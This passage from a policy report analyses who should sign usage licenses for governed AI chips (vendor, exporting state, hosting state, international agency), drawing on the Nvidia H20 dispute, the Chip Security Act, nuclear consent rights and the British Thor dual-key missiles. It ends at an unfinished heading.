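China has already treated a US vendor as a possible instrument of the US government. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia was selling there. The regulator's notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features in exported chips. It also claimed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material.

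The notice named no experts and gave no technical evidence. Its claim about remote shutdown is also hard to reconcile with Ansari's survey, which nine months later classed hardware off-switches as lacking working prototypes. Geopolitechs stresses that a summons is neither a penalty nor a formal cybersecurity review. A review can do serious damage. Micron, a US memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

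*Nvidia responds to security summoning* (Ma, 2025) reports that Nvidia told China Daily its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. The following week, Nvidia published a fuller statement in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which asserts that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and makes three arguments that bear on usage licenses.

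Nvidia's first argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. Requiring several signatures partly addresses this, because a thief would need several keys. But the argument also applies to firmware signing, where one company's key may already be enough to change what a chip does.

It then points to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US National Security Agency project that offered encryption with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it. CNAS also cites the chip as an example of bad design, in contrast to the security module in Apple's iPhone. The Clipper chip is a weaker comparison for usage licenses, since it let officials read private data and a usage license only lets a chip run.

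Nvidia's objection about control is harder to answer. The company accepts software such as "find my phone" because the user can choose it, but compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A chip owner can't opt out of a usage license, even if the approvers announce it openly and many of them must sign. A company that held to this position would have to reject the licensing scheme itself, including a seat among the approvers.

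Since then, Nvidia has moved toward tracking but not toward remote shutdown. In 2025 it praised monitoring software that customers used with their "knowledge and consent". Some foreign cloud companies must now accept such software to do business with Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account that it privately called chip tracking feasible, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing. Fleet Intelligence reports on chips, and nothing in these accounts indicates that it disables them.

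China's response went beyond the summons. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). China was also promoting its own chip industry, so distrust of Nvidia was probably not the only motive. But a hosting state that suspects the vendor can refuse its chips, and a licensing scheme can't verify anything about chips it doesn't cover.

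### Issuer, voter or operator

The vendor could issue licenses alone, hold one vote among several, or act as a technical operator that maintains the chips and delivers licenses but has no vote. The table compares these roles in the worked example, assuming that the approvers have closed the firmware route in the second and third roles.

| Vendor's role | Who can approve a license | Who can block one | What a valid license shows |
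|---|---|---|---|
| Sole issuer | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor agreed |
| One vote, 3-of-4 | Any three of the four | Any two, including the vendor and its home state | At least three agreed, two of which may have acted as one |
| Operator with no vote, others 2-of-3 | Any two of the other three | Any two of the other three | At least two of the three agreed |

Making the vendor the sole issuer of licenses is the quickest arrangement to set up, and might suit a government that only wants to control chips within its own borders. For chips abroad, it leaves the hosting state dependent on a foreign company, and other governments can trust the arrangement only as much as they trust that company. The vendor can contribute what it knows without holding even one vote among several, by reporting a missing chip or a suspicious buyer to the approvers and leaving the decision to them.

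The operator role fits the vendor's strengths best, provided that the approvers can agree on who signs firmware. If updates need both the vendor's and the approvers' signatures, the vendor can't loosen the rules alone. This seems safer at first, because a refusal leaves the existing rules in force, but the vendor can still veto a new ruleset or hold back an urgent security patch. A contract could require the vendor to sign approved updates within a fixed time, though the courts in the vendor's home state would probably be the most able to enforce it. If updates need only the approvers' signatures, the approvers must find engineers who can maintain firmware for a proprietary chip.

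## The exporting state as a voter

A government that can direct its chip vendor already has some influence over licenses, and it would have more if it held a signing key itself. For the most advanced AI chips, the exporting state is in practice the United States, so arguments about giving the exporting state a vote are mostly about how Washington has used its control over chip sales and how far buyers would trust it with more control.

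### One regulator with one key

In the simplest published design, a single regulator signs every license. Under this 1-of-1 rule, the regulator can approve or block any license alone. Petrie proposed this firmware design in 2024 to support the export controls that the US Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. He didn't name the licensing body, but the obvious candidate is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those controls.

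If an inspector finds chips missing from a data center, the regulator can stop signing licenses for those chips' device numbers and leave the rest running. It could also withhold licenses more widely if a developer discovered very dangerous capabilities in a new model.

For chips already abroad, the regulator would first have to get owners to install the firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. The exporting state's leverage over chips it has already let out would therefore come mainly from buyers wanting more of them.

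The regulator would still depend on inspectors to detect diversion, because a license is a small file that anyone can forward. In the case CNAS described, a smuggler showed inspectors 2,400 chips in Malaysia and then moved them to China. Under Petrie's scheme, the smuggler could have continued applying for licenses from Malaysia and emailed them to China. The regulator would have kept signing them until someone revisited the building or checked where the chips were.

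Other governments also can't learn anything about the exporter's own chips from its vote. BIS could sign any number of licenses for data centers in the United States, and nobody abroad could count them. Even if outsiders could, each license would prove only that a US agency had approved computing in the US. So the exporting state gains a fair amount of power to verify chips abroad, the hosting state loses the final say over chips on its territory, and other countries learn almost nothing. This is enough to enforce export controls, which was Petrie's aim, but it wouldn't support an agreement that also limited the exporter.

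### The Chip Security Act

Petrie hoped that firmware licensing could reach chips within about a year. More than two years later, Congress is still working on the earlier step of locating exported chips.

The Chip Security Act has been through several versions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one on 26 March 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an addition to the annual defense bill. That text, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data center chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The text names three kinds and leaves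 room for others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges signals with the chip and works out from the delay how far away it can be.

The department could vary the requirement by region and by company. It could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, although it wouldn't have to. Rehman (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) thinks the register should be compulsory because it could help to verify a later treaty. It would help a license issuer for the same reason. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, also points out that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a smuggler might have time to put the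 chips back.

The bill does not give Commerce control over whether a chip runs. Under its rules of construction, nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder the chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, overstates this clause when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause means only that courts and officials should not read the bill as an order to require them. It does not ban them, and the department would keep its other powers under export law. But the bill would not help a secretary who wanted usage licenses.

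The bill leaves a small opening for usage licenses, because within two years of the law taking effect Commerce would have to assess possible improvements, including any method it finds appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. The department could then require improved mechanisms up to two years later, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines and used "shall" where the newer one uses "may".

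The rules of construction also leave out chips inside the United States, so the Act has the same blind spot as the single-regulator design.

Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who say the bill changed little before congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put it into the defense package. The package had not yet come out, so the final wording could differ from the June text. Enactment is likely because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

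The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government only $12 million over 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten additional staff. An approver would need about ten people to spend one minute a month on each of 100,000 chips. To license exported chips individually, BIS would therefore need a much larger staff increase than the bill provides. Otherwise, it would have to approve whole data centers at a time.

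### Rules that keep changing

The Act has developed more steadily than the export rules around it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, then its second most advanced chip. The Commerce Department implemented this in January 2026 with a rule that moved applications to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the rule required independent testing in the United States and capped Chinese volumes in proportion to US sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Trump also said the US would receive 25%. These terms applied to sales and would not have let Washington stop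 an H200 from running in China afterward.

The policy hasn't led to much trade. In March the shipments were still waiting on US security requirements that might have discouraged China from buying. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defense package, would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell line for at least 18 months.

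Commerce went furthest toward control after delivery in a draft global rule that it sent to other agencies in late February. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report based on a document the agency had seen, describes terms that grew stricter with the size of the order:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need an export license. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from linking up into a cluster.
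- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- For up to 200,000, US officials might also visit the site.
- Above that, the buyer's country might have to invest in US data centers or give security guarantees.

The anti-clustering software is the most interesting item here because it would work inside the installation after the sale. In this report's terms, it is a ruleset with one rule, written by the exporting state alone. The investment condition has no bearing on where chips go or what they do. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the United Arab Emirates had already accepted a similar term, promising to spend a dollar on US AI infrastructure for each dollar it spent on its own. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft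 could help against diversion, but he thought its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. The official posting gave no reason, Freifeld (2026) reported. An administration official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

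The narrower rule, on computing power for Chinese companies, did take effect, on 19 November, and it covers chips after delivery. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it applies once a data center gives companies based in China, or in other arms-embargoed countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 rates a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule binds the current holder of the chips even if that holder had no part in the original sale. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it.

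The frequent policy changes in this record are a problem for foreign buyers. Most export rules apply to future orders, so a buyer who already has its chips can wait for a better policy. If BIS signed monthly usage licenses, each change could within a few weeks affect every installed chip.

It is also unclear who in Washington would control the vote. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block an individual export license by joint resolution. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would tie the president's hands. Congress would rarely win such a dispute, because a joint resolution normally needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. But a foreign government negotiating over licenses would still want to know whether a promise from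 the Commerce Department would hold after the next election or congressional hearing.

### Which state is the exporter?

Several governments, not only the United States, could claim that their export law governs some part of a typical Nvidia accelerator. Nvidia designs the chip in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and other tools from Japan and the US.

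Washington has responded with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with US technology or software. The November rule keeps the worldwide version for advanced chips. The Match Act, the third chip measure in the defense package, would do something similar for equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies over what companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China, then impose controls beyond US borders.

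If the approvers accepted this legal claim, only one exporting state would have a seat. Taiwan and the Netherlands might reasonably object, since either could interrupt production. But their leverage is over chips that haven't been made yet, and they can use it without a vote on chips already in operation. Giving them a seat would be a way to secure their cooperation.

Adding seats changes the result more than it might seem to. Suppose the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands each get a seat in place of the exporting state's single seat in the four-approver example. With the vendor, the hosting state and the international agency, there are now six approvers.

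| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Can the three supplier states approve alone? | Can they approve with the vendor's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4-of-6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5-of-6 | 2 | No | No |
| 3-of-4, one shared supplier seat | 2 | No | No |

The 4-of-6 rule requires roughly the same proportion of votes as the original 3-of-4 rule, but it favors the supplier side. Under the 3-of-4 rule, the hosting state and the agency could block a license together, but under the 4-of-6 rule, the three supplier states and the vendor can approve one over their objections. The 5-of-6 rule fixes this but lets any two approvers block a license.

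A shared seat avoids the problem. The three states would settle their position among themselves, perhaps by a majority, and cast one vote. The chip could verify this vote like any other, because cryptographic methods let several parties jointly produce one ordinary signature. Under majority rule, however, Taiwan and the Netherlands could outvote the United States, which now claims authority over the whole chip. Washington would probably agree to this only if the alternative were losing the other two states' cooperation on equipment.

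### The F-35 and the fear of coercion

If the exporting state held the only vote, many governments would see it as a means of coercion, whatever Washington intended. They have already had a similar argument over the F-35, a US stealth fighter that many American allies fly.

In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians publicly asked whether the United States could also disable the F-35s it had sold their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the program replied that the jet has no kill switch. But owners depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars. A country that lost these could still fly its jets, but they would become less useful over time.

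Partners in the F-35 program had earlier reasons for concern. The United States removed Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air defense missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had ordered. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the program until Washington promised it enough access to the technology to operate the aircraft independently.

Some buyers reconsidered the F-35 in 2025. Portugal's defense minister cast doubt on a possible purchase, Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 jets, and Spain decided to look at European aircraft instead. However, Britain and Denmark announced plans to buy more F-35s that year. No European manufacturer sells a comparable stealth fighter, and governments that worried about dependence often accepted it rather than buy a worse aircraft.

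Whether buyers would tolerate licensed chips likewise depends on the alternatives. The best US designs are currently hard to replace, so many buyers would probably accept a lot. But a usage license would make them more dependent than F-35 buyers are, since a chip on weekly licenses would stop within about a week of a refusal (longer if its owner had licenses in hand). China, which pushed its companies away from Nvidia on the mere suspicion of remote shutdown, would surely refuse such chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a milder version of this worry about location checks, warning that rushing unproven on-chip features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies" (SIA, 2026).

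Huizenga's June text would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors' chips every year. Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if the requirements burdened US competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips fell outside the rules. Under usage licensing, a similar waiver would give buyers a reason to develop alternatives, because a good enough foreign chip would free them from the license.

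A buyer that switched suppliers might still be subject to an exporter's vote. A country that bought Chinese accelerators would depend on China for updates and replacements, and Beijing could require usage licenses of its own.

### Would more chips be exported?

The main reply to this objection is that revocable permission could lead the exporting state to approve more sales. A regulator that can't act after delivery has to decide once, and a cautious one will refuse a buyer it is unsure about. If it could later decline to renew, a mistaken approval would last only until the license expired. Petrie made this argument to chip companies in 2024. He thought they might adopt licensing if it allowed sales that export controls would otherwise prohibit, including sales to China.

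Supporters of location checks make a similar argument. As introduced, Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) predicted that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if Washington can't track chips, it must either restrict sales broadly, which drives countries toward Chinese technology, or accept smuggling, which the group estimates at 140,000 chips in 2024.

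The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the bill doesn't require the government to give anything in return. The June text only calls for Commerce to recommend changes that would give more flexibility to countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. The CBO, however, expects the law to increase the number of export licenses the government denies. Once the mechanisms existed, Commerce could also ask for them from countries that can now buy chips freely.

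So the reply is strongest for countries that face refusal or delay. Malaysia, one of the five countries that the November rule added to the license requirement, might prefer quick approval with a revocable usage license to a long wait. For a close ally that already gets the chips it wants, a usage license adds risk and no benefit. China was offered H200s on conditions, but the sales have mostly failed, so conditional approval may not be much better than refusal in its case.

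### Consent rights in nuclear trade

The exporting state could make its vote easier to accept by limiting what the vote covers. American nuclear trade has worked this way for decades. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the United States must have a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel there. Since 1978, Congress has required new agreements to give Washington a say over certain later uses of the material.

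The buyer needs US consent to pass US-supplied nuclear material to a third country, to enrich it, or to reprocess it, which means separating out the plutonium that forms in used fuel. It also needs approval for where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium. These rights extend to fuel from other suppliers that the buyer has used in a US-supplied reactor. The veto covers steps that could lead to a bomb, but the buyer doesn't need consent to run the reactor for electricity.

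Washington can give consent case by case or in advance. Case-by-case consent makes it hard for a country with an expensive reprocessing plant to plan its work. The 1988 agreement with Japan therefore gave consent in advance for reprocessing and plutonium use at listed facilities. It ran for 30 years and has continued since, although either side can end it with six months' notice. The United States can suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rises significantly.

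Buyers have resisted these rights, and those with the strongest nuclear industries, or with another supplier, have done best. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, refused after 1978 to accept a US veto over reprocessing in its members' plants. American presidents kept the trade going with yearly waivers until a new agreement, with broad advance consent, took effect in 1996. India lost its supply of US fuel for the Tarapur power station because it wouldn't accept the new conditions, and France took over the supply in 1982. South Korea sought terms like Japan's for years, but its 2015 agreement gave it advance consent for only some of the steps.

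For chips, the exporting state's consent might be needed only for moving them to another country, linking more than an agreed number into one cluster, or renting large amounts of computing power to companies from excluded countries. The November rule is already meant to control something close to the last of these by law. A baseline ruleset could permit everything else without the exporting state's signature. The chip could probably enforce the cluster limit itself, but not the other two restrictions, so the approvers would still need inspections or location checks.

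Advance consent is harder to copy. If BIS issued a 30-year usage license, it would have nothing left to withhold. It could instead commit by treaty to renew short licenses automatically for listed data centers unless it formally suspended its consent on agreed grounds. BIS could then no longer pass off a refusal as a network fault, because a missing signature without a suspension notice would breach the treaty. The chips would still stop, though, and the buyer could only complain afterward.

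With governed chips, the exporter's refusal takes effect by itself, which is the main difference from the nuclear case. A country that reprocessed nuclear fuel without consent would break its agreement and might lose future supplies, but it would still have the fuel, and Washington would have to decide how to respond. Buyers of governed chips therefore have more reason to bargain over the scope of the exporter's vote before they install the chips.

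On paper, the Japanese agreement gives Japan the same rights over material it supplies to the United States. An exporting state could offer buyers a similar bargain by accepting their signatures on licenses for its own chips. No US bill described here proposes this.

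## The hosting state as a voter

The hosting state has the most to lose from another government's vote, because the chips are on its territory and its companies depend on them. Aarne and Petrie describe the simplest way to protect it, which is to require each chip to have its own license, signed by the government of the jurisdiction where the owner is supposed to use it. This would work well for a government that wants to control chip users at home, but other governments would learn almost nothing about what that government does with its own chips.

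### What the host gains by signing

A government can already send police into a data center or cut off its electricity. Signing licenses would let it act more precisely, for example by refusing to renew the licenses of one company in a shared data center. It could also act against governed chips it can't find, such as stolen ones, by refusing to renew their licenses. The chips would stop working when their current licenses expired.

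This control would apply to the chips assigned to a state, wherever they are, rather than to all chips in its territory. A chip can't determine which country it is in unless it measures its distance from a known server, so it would check for the signature of the government it was assigned to. A chip assigned to Malaysia and smuggled to China would still need Malaysian licenses, while a chip assigned to Singapore and quietly moved to Malaysia would need none from Malaysia.

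Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could abuse its power over licenses against individual users, for instance by refusing one to a university that had annoyed it. They suggest limiting any international scheme to real threats to international security, writing protections into national laws or even constitutions, and keeping enforcement off people's personal devices.

They also describe a blunter control, a region lock, which shuts a chip down unless it can confirm it is close enough to an authorized "landmark" server. A host that ran the server could decide where chips work without choosing among their owners. But Petrie and colleagues point out that the server could ignore particular chips if their signals identified them. Anonymous signals would help, unless the government refused to answer any chip that didn't identify itself.

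Another safeguard is to accept a license from any one of several major states, so that an owner would lose its chips only if all of them refused. This would protect a company if its own government refused to sign, but would do little to protect it from that government's police. It would also let each of those states license its own chips indefinitely.

That is a serious problem when the host is the one others want to check. Suppose two rival states promise not to train models above an agreed size, and each signs the licenses for its own chips. As with BIS licenses for data centers in the United States, neither state would learn anything from the other's signatures, and each would have to rely on the other's chips to report what work they did.

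### Four possible roles

The table compares four roles for the host, from weakest to strongest, using the same four approvers as before: the chip vendor, the exporting state, the hosting state and an international agency. The rules are worked examples.

| Host's role | Who must sign | What the host can stop by not signing | What it can permit alone | What a valid license shows outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
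| Notification only | Any two of the other three | Nothing | Nothing | At least two of the others agreed |
| One vote | Any three of the four | A license that one other approver also refuses | Nothing | At least two of the others agreed |
| Veto | The host and any two of the others | Every license | Nothing | The host and at least two of the others agreed |
| Sole issuer | The host | Every license | Every license | The host agreed |

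Under a notification-only rule, the approvers would send the host a copy of each license and warn it before refusing one. The warning would give the host time to object or to move important work to other machines. The chip couldn't easily enforce the notification rule. It could require a signed receipt from the host before accepting a license, but the host could then stop the chip by withholding the receipt, which would amount to a veto.

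One vote under a 3-of-4 rule is worth less to the host than it looks. If the host always signs for chips on its territory, each license still needs two of the other three approvers, as it would under a 2-of-3 rule without the host. The vote makes a difference only when the host wants to refuse, and then it could usually cut off the power instead. A 2-of-4 rule would help the host much more, because the host would need only one other approver to keep its chips running. Outsiders would lose a lot, since that approver might be a vendor eager to keep a customer.

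Giving the host a veto does not weaken verification for outsiders, because the license still needs two other signatures. But if the vendor follows orders from the exporting state, those two signatures may represent only one government's decision. This weakness exists whether the host has a veto, a vote or only a right to be told.

A veto over rulesets would give the host a power it lacks today. Police can close a data center, but they can't make a chip ignore a rule that the other approvers have adopted. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a coalition that writes rules to throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. A host with a veto could prevent that, but it could also block a safety rule that everyone else wanted. If every approver must agree, the most risk-tolerant one decides how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers tends to make this worse. Aarne and Petrie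 therefore suggest that smaller states could share a single approval as a bloc.

### The dual-key missiles in Britain

Britain held a host's veto over American nuclear missiles on its soil from 1958 to 1963. The United States supplied 60 Thor missiles under an agreement published in the Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1958). The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and American officers kept control of the warheads.

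*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that each launch involved two physical keys, a British officer's to start the launch sequence and an American officer's to arm the warhead. Orders reached the squadrons through separate British and American chains of command. Either government could prevent a nuclear launch and neither was supposed to be able to carry one out alone, so in the terms used for chips this was a 2-of-2 rule.

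The British government had to bargain for its position while the Labour opposition attacked it for having so little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. The government asked for a paragraph covering later missiles on US bases "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written two days before the expected signing, Macmillan asked for clearer wording on a joint decision, because the draft might lead people to think the missiles would launch automatically if an ally came under attack. He also wanted to remove a term that would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and another that would have put American crews in charge of the first squadron if the British weren't ready.

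The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, then told the House of Commons that only a "joint positive decision" could launch the missiles, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament. Several members were not convinced:

- De Freitas said that the Americans had still thought they had operational control after the agreement was published. A minister replied that control was joint, as Hansard (1958) records.
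- Beswick asked how two governments could agree on anything in the time available. The Prime Minister's answer in Hansard begins, "That is another problem."
- Frank Allaun asked whether anyone could recall or destroy a missile launched by mistake. The air secretary replied that the procedures ensured there would be no such launch, according to Hansard (1959).

In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a Thor missile. Its manufacturer and the US Air Force then began fixing the fault in all the missiles.

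Americans also had doubts about their control of the warheads. From May 1960 the warheads stayed on the Thor missiles, because fetching them from storage would have taken a day or more and Britain expected only 24 hours' warning of an attack. A description of the plan for Secretary of State Christian Herter raised the question of how the United States could claim exclusive custody of a warhead when its only real control was one of the firing keys. The Thors never received the coded locks that the US later fitted to other weapons, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed them in a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in each launch.

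Governed chips would have the same imbalance. The host has the building, the staff and the hardware, so it can always stop the chips. The other approvers' veto is weak unless the chips resist tampering very well, even by people with physical access to them.

The comparison fails in one important way. If either government withheld its key, the missiles stayed on the ground, where both governments normally wanted them. If an approver withholds a license, a working data center shuts down. Britain mainly wanted to be able to prevent a launch, and the dual key let it do that, but a state hosting AI chips mainly wants to keep them running, and a veto doesn't help it do so.

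Still, a veto can be useful in diplomacy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, 59 of the 60 Thors were at 15 minutes' readiness, according to Scott's *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Macmillan planned to offer to immobilize them to help President Kennedy negotiate, but the next day the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A state hosting chips could similarly offer to leave some of them unlicensed as a concession. Its rivals could rely on the offer if they also had to sign the licenses, but they would have to trust the host if it were the sole issuer.

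Britain could also leave the arrangement. Sandys told Parliament that either side could end it after five years, according to Hansard, and in 1962 the government decided to phase out the missiles, partly because of their cost. Leaving a chip licensing scheme would probably be more painful for a state, because its chips would stop working unless the treaty let it take over the licensing.

### Missing chips

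A host government that wants to cheat could report that some of its chips have disappeared, then run them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Since chips do sometimes go missing, the government could plausibly deny cheating. The fewer chips that really disappear, the harder the story is to believe.

The problem is most serious for agreements that rely on verification without restricting what chips can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner could prove it hadn't trained a forbidden model by accounting for all of its computing capacity. Each chip would produce a signed record of its work, and the records would have to add up to the capacity of the whole data center, so a missing chip would leave a gap in the total.

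Suppose a state hosts 100,000 governed chips and reports 1,000 of them lost. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the lost chips would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need less than ten months. But Aarne and Petrie note that even a few compromised chips could be enough to adapt or run an existing model in breach of the rules.

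With operating licenses, the remedy is to stop licensing the missing chips. If the chips really are at the bottom of the sea, the state loses nothing. If they are in a secret data center, they stop working when their licenses run out. Other governments therefore don't need to find out whether the state was lying, and a state that honestly lost chips can regain their confidence.

But this works only if the host can't produce a valid license without approvers who would object. If the host were the sole issuer, it could report the chips lost and keep signing licenses for them, and nobody outside would see the licenses pass between government offices. The host could promise not to sign, but proving that it had issued no license is much harder than proving that it had. It would need one accomplice under a 2-of-4 rule and two under the 3-of-4 rule. It would still need two if it had only a veto,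 because a veto can only block licenses and so wouldn't help it license the missing chips.

Even when the host can't sign licenses alone, refusing them won't always stop missing chips from running. The chips can run until their existing licenses are used up. A careful government wouldn't report them missing, so it could keep collecting licenses for them, like the smuggler in Malaysia, until an inspector found the racks empty. A state with a good laboratory might also remove the license check altogether.

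Rulesets deal with missing chips differently. If every governed chip blocks forbidden training runs, a hidden chip blocks them too, even if nobody knows where it is. Aarne and Petrie think this could reduce the need to track chips, but they expect some inspections to still be necessary because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection.

### What an outvoted host keeps

Unless a hosting state is the sole issuer, its licenses can lapse against its will. A baseline ruleset would limit the damage by still letting the host's chips do any work in small clusters and run anything the authorities had signed as safe.

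To qualify as a small cluster, a group of chips would confirm how many chips were connected and how much data could leave the cluster. The limit on outgoing data would stop an owner from linking many small clusters into a large one. The designers could set the permitted size at roughly what a bad actor could assemble anyway, such as a small cluster of gaming chips.

The signed work could include common scientific simulations as well as AI models, and it could run on clusters of any size. A hospital or bank using an approved model would notice little if its government lost a vote.

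Aarne and Petrie think this would make states more willing to accept a k-of-n rule, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could decline it and fall back to the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI development indefinitely, so the baseline would probably do more to reassure countries that mainly use AI than those that build it. The baseline also makes a refusal to renew less damaging, which should make approvers more willing to refuse.

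The protection has several limits:

- **Mistakes are hard to correct.** Approvers can't close a loophole by letting the baseline expire, because it is what remains after everything else has expired.
- **Approvals are permanent.** Someone may discover a dangerous use for an approved model years after it was signed as safe, and by then the approvers can't withdraw permission.
- **The list needs its own voting rule.** If each state could approve work for its own chips, a host could permit whatever it wanted and would be close to a sole issuer again. If all approvers had to agree, the host might get very little on the list.
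- **A safe size may not stay safe.** As training methods improve, a small cluster can do more, but the permitted size on old chips stays the same.
- **The technology isn't ready.** Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions, so the first states to join might have to do without it.

The baseline also weakens the safeguard against missing chips. Suppose it allows clusters of up to 16 chips, the number of H100s above which the draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring. A government that falsely reported 1,000 chips lost could run them without licenses in about 60 small clusters. It couldn't easily train a large model that way, but it could run many copies of an existing one. A separate list of chips reported missing wouldn't help much, because the government could keep the list from reaching the chips.

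### What hosting governments want

Nobody has offered a government one of these roles, so none has had to say publicly whether it would accept. China's objections to the H20 come closest to a stated position, but they were about foreign control, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of its own key. A veto would probably not satisfy it, since American approvers could still stop chips in China. The United Arab Emirates has been more accommodating, and its promise to invest in US AI infrastructure shows that a host may invest heavily in return for access.

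Many governments now talk about "sovereign compute", which usually means computing capacity on their own soil or under their own companies' control. A data center of governed chips could fit that description and still stop running because of a decision made abroad. A government that also wants to ensure the chips keep running would need to be the sole license issuer or negotiate a generous baseline.

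*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an academic paper on restricting access to AI models, proposes a middle course in which regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN or the South American bloc Mercosur would check compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local rules. The paper argues that this would keep richer countries from controlling all the verification. These powers don't include a vote on licenses, but a regional body could hold one, much like Aarne and Petrie's bloc of smaller states.

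A host would find a regional key easier to accept than a foreign one, though its neighbors could still outvote it. Outsiders would learn more from a regional signature than from the host's own, but might suspect neighbors of covering for each other. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, for example, all belong to ASEAN and came under the US license requirement in November 2026, so they share an interest in looser controls. A license could also require one signature from outside the region. If any of several outside bodies could provide it, no single one could shut down the region's chips.

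## An international agency as a voter

An international agency would neither sell governed chips nor host them, which is the best reason to give it a vote. Its staff, director and member states may disagree, and its founding treaty would determine whose view decides the vote. The four-approver example has so far ignored this by treating the agency as having a single opinion. Nobody has founded an agency to license AI chips, so the best guides to its rules are a few proposals and the older agencies that police chemical and nuclear weapons.

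### Who would decide under the proposals

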